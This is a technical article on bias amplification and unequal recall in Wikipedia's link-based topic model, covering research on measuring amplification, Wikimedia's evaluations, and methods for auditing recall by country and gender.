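The rule also applies to tags, using the share of members that editors have tagged instead of recall. In the film example, editors tagged 40 per cent of Nigerian films and 90 per cent of American ones, a ratio of 0.44. The model therefore amplifies the skew in the tags only if the ratio of its recall for Nigerian films to its recall for American ones is below 0.44. If it finds every American film and half of the Nigerian ones, the ratio is 0.5, and Nigerian films make up 4.8 per cent of its predictions. That is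 slightly more than their share of the tags, even though the model misses 500 Nigerian films.

### How researchers measure amplification

Much of the early research used photographs. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a program to recognise what people in pictures were doing. Men were the cooks in 33 per cent of the training pictures of cooking but only 16 per cent of the program's predictions, so women's share grew by 17 percentage points. Across 212 activities, the share of the gender that was more common in the training labels grew by an average of 5 points. The average was 7.2 points for activities where one gender already had more than 70 per cent.

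*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) shows that this measure can get the direction of a change in bias wrong when one group outnumbers the other overall. The pictures used in the paper showed about 2.5 times as many men as women. Men appeared in 56 per cent of the pictures with ovens, below their overall share of 71 per cent, so ovens were associated with women. The model strengthened this association by cutting the men's share by 10 points. But the measure recorded a fall in bias, because men were still the majority in the training pictures of ovens and it therefore counted ovens as associated with men.

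Wikipedia's biographies have a similar imbalance. Suppose 30 per cent of the biographies in Visual Arts are about women, but only 25 per cent of those the model finds are. Zhao and colleagues' measure would show a stronger skew towards men. Wang and Russakovsky's would show a weaker association between women and art, because women's overall share of biographies is below 30 per cent. Either way, someone looking for women artists would find fewer of them.

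Wang and Russakovsky also separated the effect of gender on the predicted object from the effect of the object on the predicted gender. Men's share of keyboard pictures rose from 70 per cent in the labels to 83 per cent in the predictions, yet the program detected keyboards in pictures of men less often than the labels recorded them. The increase came from the program predicting "man" too often when it detected a keyboard. The distinction also matters for the topic model, which predicts gender through its Women topic but not through Visual Arts.

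A simpler version appears in *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), which examines automated scoring of work by students who are learning English. It subtracts the gap between two groups in the labels from the gap in the predictions. In the film example, the gap in the labels is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. The result depends on how much the links reveal:

| Links reveal that a film is Nigerian | American films found | Nigerian films found | Nigerian share of predictions | Amplification |
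|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.5 |
| For half of the Nigerian films | 100% | 50% | 4.8% | 0 |
| Never | 100% | 100% | 9.1% | −0.5 |

The model in the middle row looks neutral because its output is compared with the tags, which are skewed. Only the model in the last row finds every film.

Wang and Russakovsky acknowledge that their measure assumes correct labels. They give the example of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. It showed almost no amplification at nearly all thresholds, but its false alarm rate differed widely between two racial groups.

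Testing against flawed labels can also misstate the size of a gap. In medical images, *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) measured a disadvantage for younger patients of 0.056 with flawed labels and 0.040 with better ones, so the flawed labels overstated the gap by 40 per cent. Wikipedia's tags, by contrast, could make the gap between American and Nigerian films look too small, as in the earlier example where editors mostly tagged well-known films.

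Small groups make all of these measures unstable. *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) proposes a measure that gives rarer attributes more weight, but not so much that random variation dominates the result. Chance in training also affects amplification. Wang and Russakovsky found that models of nearly equal accuracy could differ considerably in amplification, so a result from a single trained model needs a margin of error.

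### When a model does not amplify

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, created a skew they could control. They inverted some of the pictures in a collection to make two groups that a model could easily tell apart, then varied how often each group had the label the model was learning. When both groups had the label equally often, there was no skew to amplify. At intermediate levels of skew, the models consistently amplified it. But when they made the group harder to recognise than the label, the models weakened the skew instead.

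Links to Lagos or to Nigerian actors make an article's country fairly easy to recognise, whereas many biographies contain few links that indicate gender. Hall and colleagues' findings therefore suggest that, for a topic such as Films, the classifier is more likely to amplify a skew between countries than one between women and men. They studied only images, with two groups and two labels, so their findings are a reason to test the topic model for country first, but not a substitute for testing it.

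A model can also shrink a topic whose tags are complete. Leino, Black and colleagues showed in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) that even the most accurate possible classifier favours the larger class when the evidence is weak. In the earlier example, 30 per cent of the biographies with links like Frida Kahlo's were about women, and a model that made as few errors as possible would assign none of these biographies to Women. In the case they analysed mathematically, this effect disappeared when the two classes were the same size. In real data on drug use, 78 per cent of the records belonged to one class, but a simple classifier assigned about 90 per cent to that class.

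Lowering the threshold can restore the total. Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the threshold in Zhao and colleagues' model until it predicted as many men as the labels contained, and amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. The more elaborate correction in the original paper had reduced it only to 0.021. But matching the total does not guarantee a fair mixture. In the film example, the total is about right but includes no Nigerian films.

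Training length matters because models tend to learn the majority's patterns first. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on the majority alone, then continued with all the data, about 3 per cent of which came from the minority. The classifier needed 469 more passes through the data to learn what the minority added, although its internal numbers changed by only 0.6 per cent. The topic model made only two passes, but over far more data, so the figures are not directly comparable. The difference is still a reason to check whether longer training would help small topics more than large ones.

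The effect also depends on how many labels are missing. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) removed positive labels from a disadvantaged group, much as a tag gap does, and trained several kinds of model. For logistic regression on the COMPAS records, balanced accuracy, which counts members and non-members of a class equally, was 0.67 with all labels, 0.68 with a fifth of the group's positive labels removed, and 0.58 with four-fifths removed. A moderate tag gap may therefore do little harm, but a severe one can remove much of a group from a classifier's results.

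### Does Wikipedia's topic model amplify?

No published study appears to have measured amplification in Wikipedia's topic model, but Johnson and colleagues' test counts allow a rough calculation for the size of one topic. Their test set has 20,544 articles labelled Northern Africa, and the model assigned that label to 15,284, or 26 per cent fewer. This reduces the region's share of the test articles from 0.85 to 0.63 per cent. Whether the region also shrinks relative to Europe or North America depends on how much their counts fall in the same test. The calculation does not cover the balance between Morocco and Libya within the topic.

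The data for a fuller measurement are public. In 2024, Isaac Johnson released a file with the predicted countries and topics of every Wikipedia article. Researchers could combine it with the tags and facts from Wikidata to compare groups within each topic.

### From predictions to suggestions

Wikimedia's developers added topics to Newcomer Tasks because beginners have no editing history that could show their interests, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *[EPIC] Growth*. In the original design, an article also needed a maintenance notice to be suggested. Experienced editors add these notices when a page needs work. In a 2020 account, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Exempla Docent*, a tester warned that topics with low recall might leave articles out. An article on a Tunisian novelist could therefore be absent from the suggestions because the model missed its topic or because no editor had flagged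 its problems.

Combining topic filters increases the share of relevant articles that a search misses. A design for Content Translation on Wikimedia Phabricator includes the example of a translator who selects women's biographies related to art and Africa. In Johnson and colleagues' test, the model found about 42 per cent of the articles labelled Women and 58 per cent of those labelled Northern Africa. If the errors were independent, a search for both topics would find 0.42 × 0.58, or about 24 per cent, of the articles that belong to both. In practice the search would probably find somewhat more, because the model tends to miss several topics at once on articles with few links, which makes the errors overlap. Taking gender from Wikidata would remove one source of loss.

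If one tool misses an article, others are likely to miss it too. Wikimedia Phabricator describes plans for Newcomer Tasks, Content Translation and future suggestion tools to share one list of topics. Translators would then have to translate the topic names only once, and improving the model would help all the tools at once.

The search index can keep overlooked articles hard to find. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate what would be required to include countries in ORES* records that the gradual switch to the link-based model, which began in July 2023, had not reached rarely edited articles in 2024. An article that the old model had missed therefore had to be edited before a topic search could find it, yet topic searches are one way that editors find articles to edit.

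The country model has a similar dependence, since Johnson designed its link-based part to look up the countries already assigned to the articles that a page links to. A page with many links to articles about Japan is probably about Japan too. But if the linked articles have no country in the index, the page can't get one from them. An early version required at least three links to articles about a country, and these had to make up at least a quarter of the page's links that indicated any country, which is difficult for a very short article to meet.

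Johnson also added a correction that favours less prominent countries. A few links to Ecuador counted for more than a few to the United States, because links to the United States are so common. He had noticed that an article on a plant native to Italy and France had more links to American and British organisations, mainly because a box at the foot of the page lists botanical databases.

Better predictions can widen coverage without any change to the tools. In 2022, organisers wanted beginners on Spanish Wikipedia to get suggestions about Argentina, but the available topics covered only whole regions. While engineers discussed a temporary solution, Johnson argued that replacing the text-based model with the link-based one would greatly reduce geographic bias there, because the Spanish edition still relied on a model of English text.

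### Counting articles by topic

Researchers and the foundation also count articles by predicted topic. Wikimedia Research, the foundation's research group, lists the topic model among its resources for outside researchers. An evaluation plan on Wikimedia Phabricator includes the distribution of topics among articles that translators improved. Such counts can mislead even when nearly all the predicted topics are correct.

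Suppose one language edition has 2,000 articles about Northern Africa and another has 2,400. If the model finds 80 per cent of the first edition's articles and 50 per cent of the second's, the counts are 1,600 and 1,200, so the edition with more articles appears to have fewer. Multiplying each count by precision and dividing by recall would correct this, but only if both are measured separately for each edition. Using a single recall figure for the whole topic would leave the order reversed.

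A change of model can also distort trends. A count that rises after July 2023 may reflect the new model instead of new articles, and because the index changed gradually, the rise could continue for years. The model can also bias estimates of quality. It tends to miss articles with few links, which are often short, so the Libyan articles it finds may be longer and better on average than Libyan articles in general. A researcher who compared only these with Moroccan articles could underestimate the difference in quality.

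### Two rounds of suggestions

Repeated use can turn unequal recall into a coverage gap. Suppose an edition has 800 articles about Morocco and 200 about Libya, of which the model finds 80 and 50 per cent. In each round, beginners edit every article they see once and add one link to it. Every tenth edit also leads to a new article about the same country. The model finds new articles at the same rates as old ones, and nobody edits the articles it misses. Rounded down to whole articles, the results are:

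| | Moroccan articles (found) | Libyan articles (found) | Libyan share of all articles | Libyan share of found articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 800 (640) | 200 (100) | 20.0% | 13.5% |
| After round 1 | 864 (691) | 210 (105) | 19.6% | 13.2% |
| After round 2 | 933 (746) | 220 (110) | 19.1% | 12.9% |

Moroccan articles have gained 1,331 links, or 1.4 per article, while Libyan articles have gained 205, or 0.9 per article. The example keeps recall constant, but if the extra links also made Moroccan articles easier to find, the gap would grow faster.

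De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated a hiring process in which only people the classifier identified correctly advanced to the next round. The minority's share fell with every round. Being missed does less harm on Wikipedia, because the article still exists and editors can reach it through links, ordinary searches or their own interests. If enough of them do, the missed articles gain links and become easier to find, which counteracts the loop.

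The example also leaves out what beginners would have done without suggestions. If they would otherwise have written about European football, a filter for Africa that shows too few Libyan articles still leads to more work on those articles than no filter would.

### Suggestions that narrow gaps

Suggesting articles changes what people write. In an experiment described in Stanford News' *Stanford and Wikimedia researchers create a tool to boost article creation*, researchers emailed French Wikipedia editors lists of five important articles that their edition lacked. Suggestions chosen at random doubled the usual rate at which editors created such articles, and suggestions matched to each editor's past work tripled it. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, the Wikimedia Foundation wants to use translation suggestions to help groups of editors fill particular gaps.

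Matching suggestions to past edits can misjudge an editor's interests, because those edits reflect what the editor happened to see as well as what they like. Houtti, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Recommender Systems to Reduce Content Gaps on Peer Production Platforms*, imagine a man who edits footballers' biographies while watching the men's World Cup final. A program might infer that he prefers articles about sport or men, when he would happily edit any biography he came across.

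Houtti and colleagues tested the alternative with SuggestBot, a program that sends English Wikipedia editors lists of 30 articles based on their past edits. From September to December 2022 they replaced some of the usual suggestions with the most relevant articles about women, the Global South or topics such as health and the environment. Other replacements were equally far from the editors' interests but did not belong to these groups, to separate the effect of the subject from the effect of lower relevance. The table compares the results with the same months of 2021:

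| | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Women's share of suggested biographies | 23.0% | 41.7% |
| Women's share of suggested biographies that editors then edited | 30.0% | 40.5% |
| Global South's share of suggested articles with a region | 27.7% | 30.9% |
| Global South's share of those that editors then edited | 22.3% | 29.3% |

Editors took up 1.5 per cent of all suggestions, compared with 2.0 per cent a year earlier. The researchers attribute the drop to a general decline in editing, since the rate had already fallen to 1.2 per cent in August, before the experiment began. They found no significant difference in uptake between the articles about women and the usual suggestions.

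That last result is less certain than it sounds, because only 57 of the 3,781 substituted suggestions of women's and non-binary people's biographies led to an edit. The published coefficient and test statistic imply that the odds of an edit could have been anywhere from about a third lower to about a fifth higher than for ordinary suggestions. Even at the lower end, nearly doubling women's share of the suggestions would have increased editing of their biographies. The evidence for the Global South is weaker, because its share of suggestions hardly changed and about a fifth of the edited articles in that group were about India.

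Houtti and colleagues identified women and regions from Wikidata, so the topic model's recall did not affect their choice of articles. Their experiment shows that editors will work on articles about underrepresented subjects when a tool can find those articles. A tool that relied on the topic model could reserve a fifth of its suggestions for Libya and still suggest only the 100 Libyan articles the model had found, and none of the other 100. Including some articles that score just below the threshold would reach more of the missing ones but add some irrelevant suggestions. SuggestBot's users seem to have tolerated a similar loss of relevance. The program normally passed over 461 candidates before finding a suitable article, and 865 for the women's biographies.

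## What tests of Wikipedia's topic models have found

In the Wikimedia Foundation's November 2022 test, the current version of the link-based topic model found about four in five of the labels that come from editors' tags (a recall of 0.795). Of the labels the model assigned, 88.1% matched those tags (a precision of 0.881). English articles have 2.5 labels on average, so the model misses roughly one label for every two articles. Recall varies by topic, and it falls to 0.676 when every topic counts equally.

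### Large topics and small ones

Both recall figures come from the same predictions. *Micro* recall pools all the labels in the test, so a topic with a million labelled articles counts a hundred times as much as one with ten thousand. *Macro* recall is the plain average of the 64 topics' own recalls:

micro recall = labels found in all topics / labels in all topics

macro recall = sum of the 64 recalls / 64

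Suppose there were only two topics, and the model found 900 of the 1,000 articles in one and 50 of the 100 in the other. Micro recall would be 950 / 1,100, or 0.86, and macro recall would be (0.9 + 0.5) / 2, or 0.70. Macro recall is lower because the model does worse on the small topic.

Macro recall is 12 points lower than micro recall, which means that recall tends to be lower in small topics. Precision differs much less (0.881 micro, 0.841 macro), so small topics are affected more by missed articles than by wrongly included ones.

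Small topics include Libraries and Information as well as the regions of Africa, so these averages alone are not evidence of geographic bias. Results for single topics are more useful. In Johnson and colleagues' 2020 test, recall was 0.577 for Northern Africa and about 0.42 for Women, compared with that year's macro average of 0.678. Small size can't explain the result for Women, which had more test articles than all of Africa. Missing tags and uninformative links are more likely causes. The Women label also covers articles that aren't biographies, so recall for women's biographies alone could differ somewhat.

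A lower threshold would recover some of the missed articles, but the model would probably still perform worse on small topics than on large ones. *Average precision*, which summarises precision across all thresholds, was 0.893 micro and 0.796 macro in the 2022 test. Part of that difference is hard to avoid, because a rare topic has far more articles outside it, relative to its size, that the model could include by mistake.

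Retraining on newer tags has barely changed the results. Between the 2020 and 2022 tests, micro recall went from 0.793 to 0.795 and macro recall from 0.678 to 0.676. In autumn 2024, Isaac Johnson retrained a prototype of the next version on data two months newer, with small changes to the topic list, and noticed no sizeable difference. This stability is useful for tools that rely on the model, but it also suggests that routine retraining won't raise recall for small topics to the level of large ones.

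### Links, words and Wikidata facts

Johnson and colleagues compared the link-based model with the text-based one and with a third model, which predicts topics from the facts that Wikidata records about a subject:

| Model and test articles | Precision, micro | Precision, macro | Recall, micro | Recall, macro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-based, English | 0.883 | 0.846 | 0.817 | 0.723 |
| Link-based, English | 0.866 | 0.826 | 0.808 | 0.719 |
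| Wikidata-based, English | 0.891 | 0.854 | 0.796 | 0.679 |
| Link-based, all languages | 0.877 | 0.836 | 0.793 | 0.678 |

In English, the text-based model had slightly better recall than the models based on links and facts. The researchers compared the models as the foundation would deploy them, so each had a different number of training examples. But all three learned from the same English tags, and each missed between 28 and 32 per cent of the average topic's articles. The type of input made little difference to recall, which suggests that the labels, or the topics themselves, limit it at least as much.

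When the link-based model is used beyond English, its micro recall drops only slightly, but its macro recall drops by four points. Since the last row includes English articles, the macro drop in other languages is probably a little larger. Johnson and colleagues conclude that the model performs no worse beyond English, but these results suggest that small topics lose more recall than large ones. Shorter articles with fewer links could be one reason.

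A contributor to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Topic classification* also compared the link-based and text-based models' predictions on about 500 examples in 2020. A quick look showed that the link-based predictions had high precision and "not so high recall". This only weakly supports the other results because the text-based model's output served as the reference. If the text-based model assigned a topic wrongly and the link-based model left it out, the topic still counted as missed.

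### 3,200 judgements for each model

Articles without an English counterpart have no labels to test against, so Johnson and colleagues also relied on the human evaluation of autumn 2020. They picked Arabic, Czech, English, French and Vietnamese for geographic range and because those editions' editors were willing to try new tools. For each topic and language, evaluators judged whether the topic was right for ten random articles that had scored above 0.5. This produced 3,200 judgements each for the link-based and text-based models.

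| Language | Precision, text-based | Precision, link-based | Topics below 7 out of 10, text-based | Topics below 7 out of 10, link-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 90.9% | 94.7% | 4 | 2 |
| Czech | 74.5% | 81.4% | 17 | 11 |
| English | 85.5% | 89.5% | 7 | 6 |
| French | 79.7% | 88.0% | 11 | 5 |
| Vietnamese | 79.7% | 91.3% | 14 | 2 |

The link-based model did better in every language, averaging 89.0 per cent against 82.1 for the other model. Each percentage is based on 640 articles, so chance alone could shift it by roughly two to three points either way, which is too little to explain the large differences in French and Vietnamese.

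In English, human judges rated the link-based model four points higher than the text-based model, but it scored two points lower when measured against the tags. The tag scores here are macro precision, which weights every topic equally, because the judges saw ten articles from each topic. The link-based model scored 89.5 per cent with the judges and 82.6 per cent against the tags. Missing tags would produce such a gap, because they make some correct predictions count as mistakes. But the text-based model scored only one point higher with the judges than against the tags, and it isn't obvious why missing tags should have hurt one model so much more than the other.

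The procedure may have favoured the link-based model a little. The evaluators worked from a spreadsheet with a labelled tab for each model, so they knew which one they were judging, and their instructions were to start with the link-based tab. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, the organiser expected the job to take about three hours, which is about eight seconds for each of the 1,280 articles. Most languages seem to have had only one evaluator, so there is no measure of how often evaluators would have agreed.

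Evaluators also followed different rules. One gave zero to every article in the Geographical topic, because they expected general terms rather than individual landforms. Ten zeros lower a language's score by 1.6 points. The Vietnamese evaluator rejected plants and animals in regional topics when the Vietnamese article didn't mention where the species lived, even though the model might have chosen the right region. The French evaluator rejected most disambiguation pages, which only list articles with similar names. Comparing two models within a language is safer than comparing languages, because the same people judged both models.

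Ten articles are too few to judge a single topic. The foundation's basic standard is 70 per cent precision, or seven correct out of ten, and a topic could easily land on the wrong side of it by chance:

| True precision of a topic | Chance of at least 7 correct out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 60% | 38% |
| 70% | 65% |
| 80% | 88% |
| 90% | 99% |

A topic that falls well short of the standard would still pass nearly four times in ten.

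### Central Africa and other weak regions

The evaluators' comments are more informative about regions than their scores. In the text-based results, one evaluator found many articles under Western Africa that didn't fit. The French evaluator saw species articles everywhere, including nine of the ten articles under Politics and Government.

Most of the articles in the link-based results were right, and the complaints about regions were instead that some topics were very narrow, as in the all-Moroccan and all-South African samples. Other subjects were narrow too. In Vietnamese, every article under STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) was about a plant or an animal. The evaluator accepted them but thought users would expect more variety. Johnson replied that he had started work on a country classifier to deal with the regional pattern, and that other topics might also need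 a way to vary the results.

The text-based model's regional problems were already visible in February 2020, when the Wikimedia Foundation had evaluators check both the scores copied from English articles and a version trained on local-language articles. For each topic, they checked the first ten results among articles that needed easy edits. The locally trained version got nine or ten right for 53 of the 64 topics in Arabic, 37 in Korean and 33 in Vietnamese.

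Central Africa was the worst-performing topic across all languages. One evaluator found articles about Korean people and Japanese anime listed under it. The locally trained version returned 13,040 articles for the topic, and none of those visible was about Central Africa. The organisers' list of weak topics also included Southern Africa and South Asia, but no region of Europe or North America. In Arabic, articles about Moroccan sports championships repeatedly appeared under unrelated topics. These articles shared a template, a ready-made block that editors insert into many pages.

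Even when a model rarely makes mistakes, most of the articles it assigns to a small topic can be wrong. Suppose an edition has 500,000 articles, of which 500 are about Central Africa. If the model wrongly assigned the topic to 2.5 per cent of the others, it would add about 12,500 irrelevant articles. Even if it found all 500 correct ones, fewer than one result in 25 would be relevant. The same error rate would affect results for Europe far less, because many more articles are about Europe.

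In Korean and Vietnamese, the copied English scores did better on average than the locally trained model. The organisers suggested that local articles might be shorter than the English ones, giving the model less text to work with, or that articles found only in the local language might cover more obscure subjects, which are harder to classify. If obscurity is the cause, predictions would be worst for people like the Tunisian novelist who has no English article. The foundation could have tested this by scoring the local model separately on articles with and without an English counterpart, but it reported no such comparison.

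The February test also favoured the copied scores, because it measured only whether the results were right. A version can do well on its first ten results even if it leaves out nearly all the relevant articles. For Central Africa, the version with copied scores returned just 27 articles.

In Halfaker's *Follow-up cleanup to topic models*, Marshall Miller asked whether anyone would fix the weaker topics, "especially" Central Africa, and added a task with a tester's details of the problem. Producing more topic models then took priority. None of the comments on the link-based model that October singled out Central Africa. This is mildly encouraging, but there were only a handful of evaluators, so it is not much evidence that the problem had gone.

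### Biographies of women

The text-based model did better in the human evaluation on only a few topics, including Women. That makes sense, since it can use pronouns in the text. Johnson and colleagues warn against reading much into results from so few articles per topic, but they suggest that Wikidata may be a far better source for gender because mistakes about it are so sensitive.

These judgements concern only the articles that each model listed under Women. They don't reveal which model finds more women.

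### Articles that nobody checked

The human evaluation measured precision but not recall, because evaluators saw only articles that a model had already assigned to the topic. An article on a Libyan town that scored 0.4 for Northern Africa, too low to be assigned the topic, could not have appeared. The evaluation also didn't measure how evenly the articles were spread across a region's countries. Ten correct articles about Morocco would score ten out of ten, as would two each from Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia, Libya and Egypt.

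A random sample of all articles avoids this problem. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, Johnson checked the country model in 2024 on 50 random articles, which let him see countries that the model had left out. But random sampling is slow for a rare topic. Only 0.85 per cent of the articles in the 2020 test set had the Northern Africa label, so a reader would expect to find eight or nine in 1,000 random articles like them.

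The choice of languages also limits the results. All five editions had editors with time to test new tools, and none is in a language native to sub-Saharan Africa. High precision in Vietnamese is a good sign for other languages, but articles in the Hausa or Zulu editions may have fewer links and different subjects.

### Measuring errors for separate groups

The foundation's tests never compared the topic model's errors between women and men or between countries within a topic. A research project made such comparisons for other models in ORES, the foundation's former machine-learning service. These models estimated whether an edit was damaging and whether the editor had acted in good faith. The charts in Wikimedia Commons' *Wikimedia ORES bias analysis* compare the models' errors by gender, by geographic region, and between newcomers or anonymous editors and everyone else.

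The project used several measures, including false positives, false negatives and *calibration*. For the model of damaging edits, a false positive is a harmless edit that the model flags, and a false negative is a damaging edit that it misses. The model is well calibrated if its scores match outcomes for every group, so that about 20 per cent of each group's edits with a score of 0.2 are damaging. Calibration matters because newcomers may make more damaging edits than experienced editors do, in which case higher scores for newcomers would not be unfair by themselves.

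The project's clearest reported results concern editors, not the subjects of articles, and cover the 25 wikis that used the models, with thresholds chosen for the best overall accuracy. Groceryheist's chart *Goodfaith miscalibration pred newcomers and anons.png* shows that the good-faith model underestimated how many edits were made in good faith, especially for newcomers and anonymous editors. Groceryheist's *ORES damaging calibration errors by newcomers and anons.png* shows that the damage model missed some damaging edits overall, and that its errors most favoured established, registered editors. The topic model's single threshold of 0.5 could similarly produce different errors for different groups of articles, but error rates for edits can't show how large those differences would be.

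Editors can also look for errors in ORES themselves with *ORES-Inspect*, a tool built on 35.6 million edits that people made to English Wikipedia in 2019. It picks out edits that the model predicted were damaging but nobody undid within a year, and edits that the model predicted were not damaging but somebody did undo. Checking these edits turns up the model's mistakes much more efficiently than checking edits at random.

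A similar tool for topics could make one list of articles that editors had tagged as films but the model had missed, and another of untagged articles that the model had assigned to Films. Editors could add missing tags from the second list, and many Nigerian titles in the first would be a warning sign that the model overlooks Nigerian films. But neither list would include a Nigerian film that editors had not tagged and the model had scored low, because the tags and the prediction would agree.

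## How to tell missing articles from missed articles

### Ten articles about Morocco

Johnson and colleagues could not say whether the edition or the model was the reason for their all-Moroccan sample. The sample alone cannot settle the matter, because a country's share of the predictions depends on both. If every article that the model assigns to the topic really belongs there, then

Morocco's share of predictions = Morocco's share of articles × (recall for Morocco / recall for the whole region).

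Morocco could have 80 per cent of the predictions because it has 80 per cent of the articles and average recall, or because it has 40 per cent of the articles and twice the average recall.

Even a sample of ten articles can put a lower bound on the Moroccan share of the pool of articles assigned to the topic. If that share were *p*, the chance of drawing ten Moroccan articles would be *p*¹⁰, which is below 5 per cent when *p* is below 0.74. At 95 per cent confidence, at least 74 per cent of the pool was therefore Moroccan. This figure is a little too high because it assumes the sample was chosen in advance, when an evaluator actually picked it out for being odd. If one country made up 60 per cent of every pool, any single sample would have a 0.6 per cent chance of coming entirely from that country. But five African regions in five languages make 25 samples, and the chance that at least one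 of them would do so is about 14 per cent.

Across all language editions, Morocco has about 28 per cent of the country model's assignments for the region, counting Western Sahara. Unequal recall alone does not easily explain the gap between this share and 74 per cent, though the gap looks like evidence against the topic model. Recall for Morocco cannot exceed 100 per cent, so Morocco's share of predictions cannot exceed its share of articles divided by the region's recall. The region's recall was 57.7 per cent in Johnson and colleagues' test, so with 28 per cent of the articles, Morocco could supply at most 49 per cent of the predictions. A share of 74 per cent would require the region's recall in that edition to be below about 38 per cent.

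Recall could have been that low, since the test counted only tagged articles and combined all the editions. But an unusual mix of articles in that edition was probably at least partly responsible. Johnson and colleagues did not name the edition, but it could be Arabic, where evaluators had already noticed many articles about Moroccan sports championships. Alshahrani, Wali and Matthews (2022), who compared the Arabic-language Wikipedias, point out that many entries in an edition may be translations or the work of automated tools. One energetic editor or bot can therefore change a country's share.

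The championship articles also share a template, so they have many of the same links and therefore similar scores. Articles like these tend to pass or fail together. If they passed, they would raise both Morocco's share of the articles and its recall.

The threshold may have contributed too, if many of the edition's Libyan articles scored just below 0.5.

### Two editions with the same predictions

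In the invented example below, each edition has 1,000 articles about Northern Africa, and the model finds 600 of them:

| | Edition A: articles | Edition A: found | Edition B: articles | Edition B: found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | 800 | 480 (60%) | 500 | 480 (96%) |
| Other countries | 200 | 120 (60%) | 500 | 120 (24%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 1,000 | 600 (60%) |
| Moroccan share | 80% | 80% | 50% | 80% |

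The model's predictions include 480 Moroccan articles and 120 others in both editions. Overall recall is also the same, so even a perfect test of the whole topic could not tell the editions apart. Edition A needs more articles about Libya, Tunisia and their neighbours, but Edition B already has them, and the model would miss most of the articles added by a campaign to write more.

In real cases, both causes can be present. If an edition had twice as many Moroccan articles as others, and the model's recall for them was twice as high, Moroccan articles would again make up 80 per cent of the predictions. An audit therefore has to measure how much each cause contributes.

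### Measuring recall for each country

An audit begins with a reference set, which for the French edition could be every article about a person whose Wikidata record lists citizenship of a Northern African country, plus every article with coordinates inside one. The auditor should fix this list before looking at the model's scores. The number of listed articles for each country then estimates how the edition's articles are divided among the countries, and the share of each country's listed articles that the model assigned to Northern Africa estimates recall for that country. In edition B, a good reference set would show equal numbers of articles about Morocco and the other countries but very unequal recall.

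Each recall figure needs an interval, because small samples vary by chance. Kronk used the *Wilson interval* in her audit of Wikidata, and it works well for small groups too. For a share *p* of *n* articles, its 95 per cent limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

If the model found 24 per cent of the listed articles about a country, the limits would be:

| Articles in the reference set | Found | 95% interval for recall |
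|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6 | 11% to 43% |
| 50 | 12 | 14% to 37% |
| 100 | 24 | 17% to 33% |
| 400 | 96 | 20% to 28% |

Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, excluded any group with fewer than 25 cases. That rule removes the least reliable figures, but an interval 32 points wide is still of little use for comparing countries. An auditor needs about 100 articles per country to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between recalls of 60 and 40 per cent, and nearly 400 for a difference between 60 and 50 per cent. These calculations treat articles as independent, so a block of articles that share a template provides much less evidence than its size suggests.

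Tomar also recommends publishing a baseline beside every rate. In an experiment with American census data, Tomar trained models to predict facts such as income and employment, then hid some people's race and sex from the methods meant to make those models fairer. The audit then recommended a different method in 37.3 per cent of comparisons. When Tomar kept all the labels and reran the audit with a different random seed, the recommendation changed in 53.8 per cent of comparisons. The reruns also drew different samples of people, so the two rates are not strictly comparable, but without the second, readers could take the first as evidence that hiding the labels had a large effect.

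A Wikipedia auditor could get a simple baseline by randomly splitting the Moroccan articles into groups as small as the Libyan one and comparing their recalls. A gap between Morocco and Libya would deserve attention only if it was clearly larger than the gaps between these groups. Rankings need the same caution, because a country may rank as the worst served of fifty partly by chance. In Tomar's experiment, the group with the worst accuracy changed in 58.4 per cent of comparisons between runs that differed only in their seed.

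### Links, occupations and thresholds

A difference in recall between countries does not show what caused it. Suppose the model finds 40 per cent of articles with fewer than ten links and 80 per cent of the rest in every country. If 20 per cent of Moroccan articles and 70 per cent of Libyan ones have fewer than ten links, recall is 72 per cent for Morocco and 52 per cent for Libya. The 20-point difference disappears when only articles with similar numbers of links are compared.

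The model still misses nearly half of the Libyan articles, so an audit should publish the comparison both with and without the adjustment for links. The unadjusted comparison shows what someone searching for Libya would experience, and the adjusted one suggests that adding links would help more than adding tags. Adjusting for links also hides part of the coverage gap's effect, because an article cannot link to subjects that its edition does not cover.

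An auditor can treat article length and age in the same way. For gender, occupation matters most, because so many men's biographies are about athletes. An auditor would compare female footballers with male footballers and female novelists with male novelists. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Outlinks model card*, an early draft, proposed that developers could break results down by any combination of topic, language, region, gender, number of links and article age, but it listed only topic and number of links as factors in the evaluation.

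Next, the auditor varies the threshold. In edition B, the model missed 380 articles about countries other than Morocco. If 200 of them scored between 0.3 and 0.5, lowering the threshold to 0.3 would raise recall for those countries from 24 to 64 per cent. If it added only ten Moroccan articles, Morocco's share of the correct predictions would fall from 80 to about 60 per cent. The auditor would also have to check how many irrelevant articles the lower threshold added. If most of the 380 scored below 0.05, no practical threshold would recover them, and the model would need better training labels or more informative links.

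### Reading the articles the model missed

Checking only the articles that a model has assigned to a topic can make a poor model look excellent. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) gives an example from outside Wikipedia, in which a language model labelled the remote jobs among 35,618 LinkedIn postings. The model seemed to wrongly label fewer than one per cent of the other postings as remote, and most of those labels turned out to be correct. Someone who checked only the labelled postings would have approved the model, even though it had missed 55 per cent of the remote jobs.

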